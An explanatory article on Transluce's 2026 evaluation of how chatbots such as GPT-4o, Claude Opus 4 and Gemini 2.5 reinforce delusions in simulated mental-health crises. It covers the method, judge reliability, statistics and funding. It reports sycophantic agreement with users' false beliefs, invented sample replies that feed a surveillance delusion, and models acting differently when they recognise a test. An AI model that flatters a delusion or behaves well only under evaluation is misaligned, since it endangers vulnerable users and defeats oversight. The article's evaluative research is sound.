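# Delusion reinforcement in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and newer chatbots: Transluce's 2026 evaluation

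## GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and the reinforcement of delusions

On 31 August 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, AI models from 2024 and 2025, had reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations. The newest models in the evaluation did so in about 2% to 36%.

Here, a chatbot reinforces a delusion when its reply confirms a user's false belief, adds to it or acts on it. The users in the evaluation were language models that Transluce instructed to write like people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, so nobody in an actual crisis took part.

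Transluce is a San Francisco lab that studies how AI systems behave. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a speaker profile from a Singapore conference, the lab launched in October 2024, and Steinhardt, a former research scientist at OpenAI, is its co-founder and chief executive. In their letter, the founders describe Transluce as independent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave it special access for this study under legal agreements, whose template Transluce has published.

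Axios covered the results in *Study* (2026) on the day of release, when OpenAI, Google and other companies faced lawsuits over users who had died by suicide. Coverage continued into September and was not always accurate. Jordan News, in *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026), referred to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, instead of GPT-4o. It also attributed the 82% figure to previous studies, though it came from Transluce's own tests.

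### Delusion, psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation

A delusion is a fixed false belief held despite strong evidence against it. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives two typical examples: that people on television are sending the person special messages, and that others are trying to hurt them. Grandiose delusions, such as the belief that one has a cosmic mission, are also common.

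Psychosis is the broader state in which someone loses touch with reality. It usually involves delusions and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not), and sometimes incoherent speech. NIMH cites estimates that between 15 and 100 in every 100,000 people develop it each year. Genetic risk, brain development, stress and trauma all contribute, and lack of sleep can too. A person can also have delusions with few other symptoms. Psychiatrists diagnose delusional disorder when delusions last at least a month without prominent hallucinations or the other symptoms of schizophrenia. People with that diagnosis often manage work and relationships comparatively well.

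Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood. The UK National Health Service's page *Bipolar disorder* lists racing thoughts, fast speech, little need for sleep, overconfidence and impulsive spending among the signs of mania. Severe mania can also involve delusions. Transluce reports reinforcement of delusions and mania as a single figure.

The third condition that Transluce simulated was suicidal ideation, which the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference, define as thinking about, considering or planning suicide.

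### "AI psychosis" and the question of cause

Newspapers often call cases of this kind "AI psychosis". Mental health experts told The Washington Post (2025) that the phrase is an informal label, not a clinical diagnosis, and the newspaper compared it to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that it also overstates the clinical picture. The cases that have emerged consist mostly of delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a primary psychotic illness. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which leaves open whether the AI caused the delusions.

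It is hard to settle whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, describes four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that pushes the user towards risky acts. As an object, it becomes what the delusion is about, for instance when the user decides that it is conscious or has supernatural powers. Only the catalyst role amounts to causing the illness. Torous gives the example of a person already developing schizophrenia who starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. But someone whose illness is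 under control can get worse from the lost sleep and isolation of staying up night after night in a pretend romance with a chatbot.

Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but did not see one, and considers it very rare for a chatbot to be the catalyst. Morrin (2026) sounds more worried in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article from clinicians and researchers, which reports that many clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Torous is talking mainly about people who arrive at a hospital with an illness that AI started, while Morrin is describing convictions that grow during use, whatever started them. Nicholls and colleagues note that some documented cases involve people with no psychiatric history, but that nobody can yet separate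 the cases that chatbots caused from those they worsened and those that merely coincided with their use.

Transluce's percentages measure how the models replied to simulated users, who cannot fall ill, so they don't show whether chatbots cause delusions. A model can also reinforce a delusion that began years before the first message. The 82% figure is therefore not the share of vulnerable users who come to harm.

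### Why clinicians neither agree nor argue

The clinical literature cautions psychiatrists against both agreeing with a delusion and arguing about it. González-Rodríguez and Seeman (2020), in *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, give the example of a patient who accuses a nurse of theft. The psychiatrist can sympathise with how terrible it is not to find something one wants, without accepting that the nurse is a thief. They consider it always futile to argue about whether a delusion is true, but they do not want the psychiatrist to pretend to agree either. The psychiatrist should respond to the patient's distress, which is real, and stay neutral on whether the belief is accurate.

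In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded first meetings between five psychiatrists and 14 patients at a hospital in Rome. In 127 of the 296 passages where a psychiatrist addressed a delusion, the psychiatrist only drew out what the patient believed. In another 117, the psychiatrist challenged the belief or suggested another explanation, which sometimes put the patient on the defensive. One patient believed that worms were eating their body. When the psychiatrist pointed out that the patient's parents disagreed, the patient replied, "I am decomposing". In another part of the interview, the psychiatrist explored what the patient did about the worms and learned that the patient had been putting hydrochloric acid on their skin. A patient who feels attacked may not mention something like this, which a clinician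 badly needs to know.

The evidence for this advice is fairly thin. Zangrilli and colleagues did not measure how their patients fared afterwards, and González-Rodríguez and Seeman acknowledge that the recommendations they collected have support only from individual patients and families, and that rigorous trials have yet to be done. A more straightforward reason not to agree with a delusion is that agreement gives the patient one more reason to believe something false, and some people act on their delusions.

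*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) calls the recommended approach "non-collusive empathy". The listener acknowledges what the person is going through, avoids endorsing the belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help.

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot, "The streetlight outside has flickered three nights running, always when I think about my old job. They're watching me." A chatbot that reinforces the delusion might reply, "Three nights in a row is unlikely to be chance. Let's keep a log of each flicker so you can see what they respond to." One that does not reinforce it might reply, "That sounds frightening, and you must be worn out. I don't know why the light flickers, but I have no reason to think your old employer is behind it. Have you been sleeping? Is there someone you trust who could come over tonight?"

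Both replies are friendly, but the log suggested in the first only makes sense if the employer really is watching, and every entry in it will look like further proof. That reply may still seem the more helpful one because it gives the user something to do. The second reply offers sympathy without accepting the premise, and turns to sleep and company, which matter whatever is wrong with the streetlight. A model might also fail more subtly by advising the user to stay safe by keeping away from the windows, which sounds cautious but still treats the surveillance as real.

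### Sycophancy and long conversations

Researchers usually attribute replies like the first one to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interests. Much of it comes from training. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer collects people's judgements of which answers they prefer and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. People often like being agreed with, so the process can reward agreement along with usefulness, even if nobody intends it to. Aquilina and colleagues treat sycophancy as the primary mechanism behind delusion reinforcement. Nicholls and colleagues more cautiously list it alongside two other features of chatbots: they sound authoritative even where they lack reliable knowledge, and people readily respond to them as if to another person.

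Sycophancy may also take more than one form. Nicholls and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates open praise and affirmation from the less obvious mirroring of the user's view of the world. The two do not always occur together. In the streetlight example, a model could give no compliments and still assume the surveillance is real. Training a model not to flatter users therefore does not necessarily stop it from accepting their delusions, which is the most important problem here.

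Long conversations can strengthen this tendency. A model composes each reply from the text in its context window, which limits how much of the conversation it can take into account at once. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens (units of text), or about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, or over 90,000 words at the same rate. Models adapt to patterns in the text in this window. If it contains fifty pages about surveillance, including the model's own earlier agreement, the model is likely to keep agreeing. Some products also carry personal details over from one conversation to the next. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this expansion of context.

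### The three older models and how to reach them

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was the main model in ChatGPT until August 2025. It had a reputation for people-pleasing, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update to it as too sycophantic. Some users became strongly attached to the model. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, they objected so much that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these users had said they needed more time to move over work such as creative ideation. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it on any given day. ChatGPT has over 900 million users by OpenAI's count, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

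Google DeepMind introduced the first of its Gemini 2.5 family of models in March 2025. Google used the family in its Gemini app for most of that year, before Gemini 3 Pro followed in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the most capable model of its generation. It was available only to paying customers, so it probably reached far fewer people than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5.

People can use a model through a consumer app or through an API, and the difference affects how to read nearly every figure about these three models. Most people use an app such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which adds standing instructions that the user does not see, memory of earlier conversations, filters, and sometimes a banner with a crisis-line number. Developers and most outside evaluators use the API, a programming interface through which their software sends text to the model and receives the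 reply without the app's additions. The same model can therefore behave differently in the two settings.

According to Transluce, the older generation was available only through the API as of August 2026. Its note gives GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as examples but does not mention Claude Opus 4, so it is less clear whether Opus 4 was still available in Anthropic's own app. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left ChatGPT. Transluce therefore could not test these models in the apps where most consumers had used them, and it cautions that they may have performed differently there. An app's filters might have stopped some bad replies, while its memory might have encouraged others.

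"GPT-4o" refers to several versions of one model. Nicholls and colleagues used the original May 2024 version in their experiment, not the highly sycophantic 2025 variant. Another version, chatgpt-4o-latest, gave developers the GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set its removal from the API for 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The GPT-4o that remains in the API may therefore be milder than the model some users talked to every day in the spring of 2025, or simply different from it.

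## How Transluce simulated users in crisis and scored the replies

Transluce invented 157 people in or near a mental health crisis, had a language model play each of them in conversation with the AI models under test, and had automated judges score the transcripts. The evaluation produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages. Transluce published the transcripts as the dataset SimMH-Chat, together with the personas, the scoring rubrics and more than a million judging results.

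### The simulated users

Each simulated user starts from a persona, a set of instructions that typically covers the person's history, their condition and what they want from the chat. An invented persona for the streetlight example might describe someone who lost a job in the spring, sleeps three hours a night, believes a former employer is sending signals through the light, and wants help decoding them. The simulating model writes an opening message, the model under test replies, and the simulating model responds to that reply.

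The simulated user and the chatbot both improvise, so models tested with the same persona can receive different messages. If a model asks about sleep, the user will probably mention the sleepless nights, and if it suggests keeping a log of flickers, the user will probably send one. This suits the study of delusions because a user following a fixed script would keep talking about the employer whatever the model replied, and the test would miss the feedback between a user and a chatbot that agrees. Improvising also adds some randomness, since the same persona and model can produce quite different conversations on two occasions.

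Transluce designed many of the 157 users as difficult edge cases. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes the percentages depend heavily on the mix of users. Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 90% of conversations with difficult users and 10% with easy ones. Its overall rate would be 74% with 40 difficult users and 10 easy ones, but 26% with 10 difficult users and 40 easy ones. The rates of 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 therefore do not estimate how often those models reinforced delusions among their real users who had them.

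Language models also struggle to play someone with a delusion, because they are trained to be agreeable, which makes it harder for them to hold on to a belief. A simulated user might give up the delusion after one gentle reply, making the rest of the conversation easy for the model under test. Or it might describe its symptoms like a textbook, making the crisis easier to spot than in real life. Either fault would help models that already respond well to obvious signs, so it could exaggerate the gap between older and newer models.

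### Usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic

Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using patterns from real conversations to make its simulated users write more like real ones. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce the anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce also released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

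Outside evaluators rarely get data like this, and it is probably the best reason to take the simulated users seriously. But Transluce had to rely on the companies' scans, which have to identify which chats concern mental health. A scan can easily find someone who writes "I feel suicidal" but may miss someone who calmly asks for help decoding a streetlight, because people with delusions often don't think of them as a mental health problem. If the scans missed many such users, the data would improve the simulation of suicidal thoughts more than that of psychosis. The data cover ChatGPT and Claude but not Gemini, whose users may write differently.

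### 77 variants, about 650 conversations each

The models came from eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They came out between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce counted 77 variants, each a model in one configuration. The same model can appear more than once, for example with different reasoning settings, so there are fewer than 77 separate models.

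The 50,000 conversations average about 650 for each of the 77 variants. If Transluce spread them evenly over the 157 users, each user talked to each variant about four times. The million messages average about 20 per conversation, or ten from the user and ten replies.

Ten replies are enough for a model to go along with a belief and start building on it, which a single-question test cannot capture. But the cases that worry clinicians involve many more replies, and the drift that Morrin described takes days or weeks. At an assumed 150 words per message, an average conversation comes to 3,000 words, or about 3% of GPT-4o's context window. The evaluation is therefore a weak test of whether very long conversations make delusion reinforcement worse, and a model that scores well might still do badly after several hundred messages.

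### The 14 behaviours and the rubrics

The judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. The group included people from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service for people in crisis. Transluce calls seven of the behaviours clinically validated, meaning that their effect on people in crisis is well understood. The other seven are exploratory behaviours that Transluce identified during the evaluation.

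Transluce's announcement describes harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions or mania, endorsing or facilitating suicide, and giving practical help with preparations for death. It also describes at least one helpful behaviour, connecting the user with human support. Transluce found grey areas too, including creative writing about a user's own possible suicide and roleplay about suicide.

The exploratory scores call for more caution, because researchers who write a rubric after noticing something worrying in transcripts will tend to pick out failures that happen to be common in those transcripts. This approach is useful for discovering problems but poorly suited to comparing how safe two models are overall.

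A few weeks after Transluce published its results, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argued that most evaluations in this field concentrate on emergencies and use broad criteria fixed in advance. OpenAI built its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. The criticism about emergencies applies to Transluce, which chose to study crises, but the one about fixed criteria applies less because half of Transluce's behaviours came out of the evaluation. OpenAI also has an interest here because its models were among those Transluce tested.

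The two replies in the streetlight example show the basic distinction in scoring delusion reinforcement. Mixed replies are harder to score. Axios reported that Transluce found helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur together, so a model may urge the user to seek support and still supply a narrative that encourages the delusion. A judge that credited the advice but overlooked the narrative would make newer models look safer than they are.

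Transluce combines ten replies into one score and reports the share of conversations, not replies, that reinforce the delusion. If a single reinforcing reply were enough to mark a conversation, and each reply had the same independent chance of being one, a model that reinforced the delusion in 16% of its replies would do so at least once in about 82% of ten-reply conversations (1 − 0.84¹⁰). A rate of about 4% of replies would be enough to mark 36% of conversations. Real replies aren't independent, since a model that has agreed once is more likely to agree again, but the example shows why "82% of conversations" can't be read as "82% of replies".

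### How reliable the judges are

Transluce used automated judges because clinicians could not have read every conversation. If reading each transcript took ten minutes, reading all 50,000 once would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The million judging results average about 20 per conversation, more than the 14 behaviours, so the judges presumably scored some behaviours more than once or in several parts.

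Transluce checked its judges and simulated users using human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Human labelling is the most important check on the judges. People score a sample of conversations without help from the judge, and the researchers count how often their scores agree with the judge's.

A similar project gives some idea of how often experts agree with an automated judge. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models and also used an automated judge. A majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half of the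 cases.

Misjudging one case in six would ruin the measurement of a model that fails 2% of the time, though it would be tolerable for a model that fails most of the time. The 83.3% figure doesn't necessarily apply to Transluce's evaluation, because ImpactBench covers 809 measures, including learning and privacy, and some may be harder to judge than delusion reinforcement.

Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of truly reinforcing conversations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of clean conversations that it correctly passes. If the true rate of reinforcement is *p*, the judge will report

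*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Take an assumed judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, which would be very good. For a model with a true rate of 2%, it catches 1.9 of the 2 bad conversations in every hundred and wrongly flags another 2 of the 98 clean ones. It therefore reports about 4%, twice the true rate, and half of the conversations it flags are false alarms. The same judge distorts high rates much less:

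| True rate | Rate this judge would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 11.3% |
| 36% | 35.5% |
| 69% | 66.2% |
| 82% | 78.3% |

Errors like these can easily change the order of models that score between 0% and 5%, as the best of the newest ones do, but they cannot move a model's score from 36% to 82%.

The best models scored about 2%, and that figure includes any false alarms, so the judge cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 2% of those models' clean conversations. It must therefore have done considerably better than 83% on those conversations.

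The results set no such limit on how many failures the judge missed. If newer models reinforce delusions more subtly than GPT-4o did, the judge may catch a smaller share of their failures. If it caught 60% of them and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 17%. Missed failures seem a bigger worry than false alarms, because they could make newer models look better than they are while leaving older models' scores about right.

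### Four conversations with one user are not four users

The size of the dataset can also give a misleading impression of precision. Suppose that 50 of the 157 users have delusions or mania and that each talks to a given model four times, which makes 200 conversations. (The 50 is an assumption.) The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* from *n* independent conversations is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

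For a rate of 82% across 200 conversations, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. But the four conversations with each simulated user are unlikely to be independent. If a model helps a user decode the streetlight in one conversation, it will probably do so in another. In the extreme case where all four always turn out alike, the 200 conversations amount to 50 independent cases, and the margin grows to about 11 points.

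The truth is probably somewhere in between. To estimate how many independent conversations a sample is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four conversations per user and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 conversations count as 80 independent ones, and the margin is about 8 points. Narrowing the margin takes more users, because running each user another hundred times would barely help if the conversations keep coming out the same.

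The main result holds even with the widest of these margins. The lowest rate among the three older models (69%) is 33 points above the highest among the newest (36%), and the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points with 50 independent cases per model. The 13-point difference between 69% and 82% is less certain, so these figures alone don't give a firm ranking of GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Very low rates are also uncertain. If a 2% rate comes from 200 independent conversations, the true rate could be between about 1% and 5%, and if it comes from 50 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

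### Comparing models on the same users

Comparisons between models are more reliable than these margins suggest, because Transluce tests every model with the same simulated users. If those users happen to be unusually difficult, they are difficult for all the models. Suppose an older model reinforces the delusions of 41 out of 50 users and a newer one reinforces those of 10, all of whom are among the 41. Then the older model alone failed with 31 users, and the newer model alone failed with none. A split this lopsided would hardly ever happen by chance. Records of real conversations don't allow this comparison, because no two people have the same conversation and people who choose different chatbots may differ in other ways.

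Because simulated users cannot be harmed, the evaluation does not show how much harm a given score represents. Two models with the same score might affect people differently if one is more persuasive, and only evidence from real users could link a rate of reinforcement to a rate of injury.

Models may also behave better because they notice that the user is not real. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's own audits, which use tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out after Transluce's evaluation, treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave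 better or worse, or by how much.

If newer models recognise simulated users more often and behave better when they do, the real improvement is smaller than the one Transluce measured. In the worst case, a newer model would recognise the test in 43% of conversations, never reinforce a delusion in those, and otherwise behave exactly as badly as the three older models. Its measured rate of delusion reinforcement would still be between 39% and 47%, while the newest models scored at most about 36%. Test awareness at that level could therefore hide a lot of bad behaviour, but it could not explain the whole improvement. However, Anthropic's audits did not consist of mental health conversations, and models might recognise a simulated user in crisis more or less often than that.

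### Transluce's agreements and funding

Transluce's headline figures come from tests through the API, which anyone can pay to use, so it did not need special access from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to produce them. It did need the companies' help to get the usage patterns and to compare the API with the consumer apps, and readers might suspect that it evaluated them more kindly in return. They can check the published template of the agreements for clauses that could compromise a study, such as a right to delay publication, but they can't tell from it what an individual company may have negotiated.

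Transluce's funding is a more serious concern. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, so people who worked for two of the developers under evaluation supplied 38% of its money. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation, and its policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control. However, the 38% includes only donations from people who worked for a developer when they gave, not those from former staff who may still own shares.

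Transluce could also come to depend on developers as customers. Its policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them. In an undated appeal for donations, it said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to grow this revenue into a sustainable business.

Transluce also published a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page states that the lab founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, includes the conditions that developers not own or govern an evaluator and that no payment depend on the findings. Transluce's policy appears to satisfy both.

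Critics think AEF-1's standard for independence is too low. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are so entangled with AI companies, through donors and through staff who move between them, that the public may reasonably doubt their independence whatever individuals intend. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1 itself. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent employment there, past consulting work or pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

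One of Bak-Coleman's examples concerns this evaluation. A co-author of Transluce's report had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists that person as a contributor to the system card, or safety document, it published for GPT-4o. Transluce's policy is broader than the AEF-1 question because it requires staff to report potential conflicts of interest in general. But it guarantees recusal only for people who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one.

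The consulting work and the donations did not visibly help the older models, since GPT-4o and Anthropic's Opus 4 are both in the group with the worst results for delusions. A bias would be harder to spot in the scores of the newest models, because all the developers benefit if their models appear to have improved. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress". Transluce had to make many decisions with no obviously right answer, such as which users to invent and how strictly to judge a mixed reply, and leniency in those decisions could unintentionally favour current products.

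The best safeguard against this is the published data. A sceptical team can have clinicians score a sample of the newest models' transcripts from SimMH-Chat, without knowing which model wrote which reply, and compare their scores with the judge's. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that the lab also planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let others run their own simulated users. However, developers can now train their models on the 157 personas and the rubrics, deliberately or because the files end up in data collected from the web, so a future model's good score on the same users will be weaker evidence of how it treats anyone else.

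## Delusion reinforcement by model generation and developer

According to Transluce's announcement, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of their simulated conversations through the API. The newest models in the comparison did so in approximately 2% to 36%, so each of them did better than all three older models.

The two ranges cover the start and end of the period Transluce studied, but not the middle. Transluce gives GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of the earlier generation, and a model from late 2025 may belong to neither group. Models released after Gemini 2.5 were not necessarily improvements. According to Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, researchers who tested Gemini 3 in a separate experiment rated it high-risk and low-safety, along with GPT-4o and Grok 4.1. The ranges also exclude models released after July 2026, such as Claude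 Mythos 5.2, and Transluce's *Research* page listed no second round of mental health tests as of 11 November.

OpenAI released GPT-4o a year before Anthropic released Opus 4. Models became much more capable during that year, yet these two scored in the same range. Unless Transluce used a late and unusually mild version of GPT-4o, this suggests that general progress did little to reduce delusion reinforcement before mid-2025, and that most of the decline came in the 14 months between Opus 4's release and the end of the evaluation.

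Some summaries, such as the one in Jordan News, leave out Claude Opus 4. Their readers would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had avoided a problem that OpenAI and Google had. Transluce introduces the finding by naming only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, as models associated with cases of suicide and psychosis, and mentions Opus 4 a few sentences later with the figures. Another Claude model of the same generation did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech that tracks how models spiral into delusional thinking with a user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored below ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, which surprised a researcher at OpenAI.

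### Published rates for the eight developers

Transluce's announcement contains few figures for individual developers. An empty cell means that it gives none.

| Developer | Older model | Older model's rate | Newest model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | within 69–82% | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | within 69–82% | |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 | within 69–82% | |
| Meta | | | |
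| SpaceXAI | | | |
| Thinking Machines | | | |
| DeepSeek | | | |
| Moonshot AI | | | |
| Newest models as a group | | | about 2–36% |

The announcement does not name the models at 2% and 36%, or the older ones at 69% and 82%. Rates for particular models are in Transluce's interactive report, which has a full table of behaviours by model.

A developer's models may not all reinforce delusions at the same rate. Most of these companies sell a large model alongside smaller, cheaper ones, and the variants at 2% and 36% could even come from the same company. Such a difference would matter a good deal to people with free accounts, who often get a smaller model than paying customers.

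Models now differ more in how often they reinforce delusions or mania. The three older models were within 13 percentage points of each other, and the worst did so about 1.2 times as often as the best. The newest models span 34 points, and the worst did so about 18 times as often as the best. Some of the increase comes from comparing more models, which usually widens the range, and the factor of 18 is uncertain because a few judging errors can double a rate of 2%. But the choice of model probably matters more now than in 2025, when someone with delusions would have fared badly with any of the three.

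### The largest fall and the lowest rate

When Axios asked the companies for comment, Google's Megan Jones Bell said "Gemini continues to improve", and OpenAI spoke of "encouraging progress". Both statements compare a company's models with its own earlier ones, so they don't help someone worried about a brother with bipolar disorder judge which chatbot is least likely to encourage his mania today.

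The company that improved most need not have the lowest rate. Take two imaginary companies whose figures fit inside Transluce's ranges:

| | Older model | Newest model | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 82% | 20% | 62 | 76% |
| Company B | 69% | 10% | 59 | 86% |

Company A can truthfully advertise the larger percentage-point drop, but its newest model reinforces delusions or mania twice as often as Company B's.

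There is a limit to how far the two rankings can disagree. Write *s* for a company's starting rate and *e* for its latest one. Company A falls by more points than Company B when

*s*(A) − *e*(A) > *s*(B) − *e*(B), which is the same as *e*(A) − *e*(B) < *s*(A) − *s*(B).

The starting rates of GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 differ by at most 13 points. So if the rates of two of these developers' newest models differ by more than 13 points, the developer with the lower rate must also have had the larger drop. If the gap is smaller, that developer's rate may have fallen less than the other's.

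Proportional falls follow the current ranking much more closely. Company A can have the larger proportional fall and still end up with a higher rate than Company B only if its latest rate is less than 82/69, or about 1.19, times Company B's. That could happen with latest rates of 11% and 10%, but not with 20% and 10%. It is therefore harder for a developer to look good in a proportional comparison by starting from a bad model, at least among these three developers.

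If the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all lie between 2% and 36%, each company's rate fell by between 33 and 80 percentage points, or 48% to 98% of its old rate. The announcement is therefore evidence of a large improvement at all three companies, but it doesn't show which improved most.

The announcement gives no starting rate for the other five developers, so it doesn't show whether their models improved. A company that entered the market in 2026 could have the best model of all but no earlier rate to compare it with. A company whose 2025 model already rarely reinforced delusions would rank low on a list of the largest falls, even though its users had been safer all along. The current rate matters most for choosing a chatbot. The size of the fall is more useful to researchers trying to work out which changes in training reduced delusion reinforcement.

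### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

Jordan News reports that the Chinese models in Transluce's evaluation did worse overall, reinforcing delusional thinking at higher rates and being less likely to direct users towards help from real people. The article gives no figures and contains errors about GPT-4o and the source of the 82%, so it is weak evidence for anything precise. Its general finding is still believable. On Spiral-Bench, where a higher score is safer, The Decoder lists DeepSeek-R1 at 22.4 points and GPT-5 at 87.

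"Chinese models" here means models from two companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which may differ so much on this measure that an average would describe neither well. In an earlier and much smaller test, *AI induced psychosis*, Tim Hua had an AI agent play nine people who became increasingly psychotic during the conversation. DeepSeek-V3 gave the worst replies of any model Hua tested, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 did not entertain the delusions. Nine personas are too few for a reliable ranking, and both companies have since released newer models.

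Release dates may also explain part of the gap. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones in general ability. If they are also behind in handling delusions, a DeepSeek model from the summer of 2026 might behave like an American one from the previous winter, and the gap would probably close without much outside pressure. If DeepSeek and Moonshot simply put less work into mental health, it might not. Comparing models released in the same month would help separate these explanations.

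Transluce's announcement summarises findings for a subset of the 77 variants and does not specify whether that subset includes the latest models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Placing these models at the 36% end of the range for the newest models would therefore be a guess. If the subset excludes them, their rates could be above 36%.

The two weaknesses are worse together. If a chatbot tells a user that a former employer is making the streetlight flicker, the user might still mention it to a sister, who would be alarmed and perhaps call a doctor. This is less likely if the chatbot never suggests talking to anyone, and the user may then discuss the streetlight only with the chatbot.

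Results through the API are also especially relevant for DeepSeek and Moonshot because both have published the weights of major models, the files needed to run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, and other businesses can build chatbots on them without the protections in the developer's own app. Hua reached most of the models in the test through OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many developers. A person using a small company's companion app may be talking to a model set up much as it was in the test.

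### Replies that urge support and still feed the delusion

Older models were more likely to produce harmful content with no safety message. According to Axios, the study found that newer models increasingly put both in the same reply, urging the user to seek support while still giving them a narrative that encourages the delusion.

In the streetlight example, an older model might have replied only that three nights in a row could hardly be chance. A newer model might give a mixed reply, such as this invented one: "You sound exhausted, and I'd really like you to call your sister tonight. As for the light, the timing does look deliberate. If they're responding to your thoughts about the job, the pattern should change when you think about something else, so try that tomorrow."

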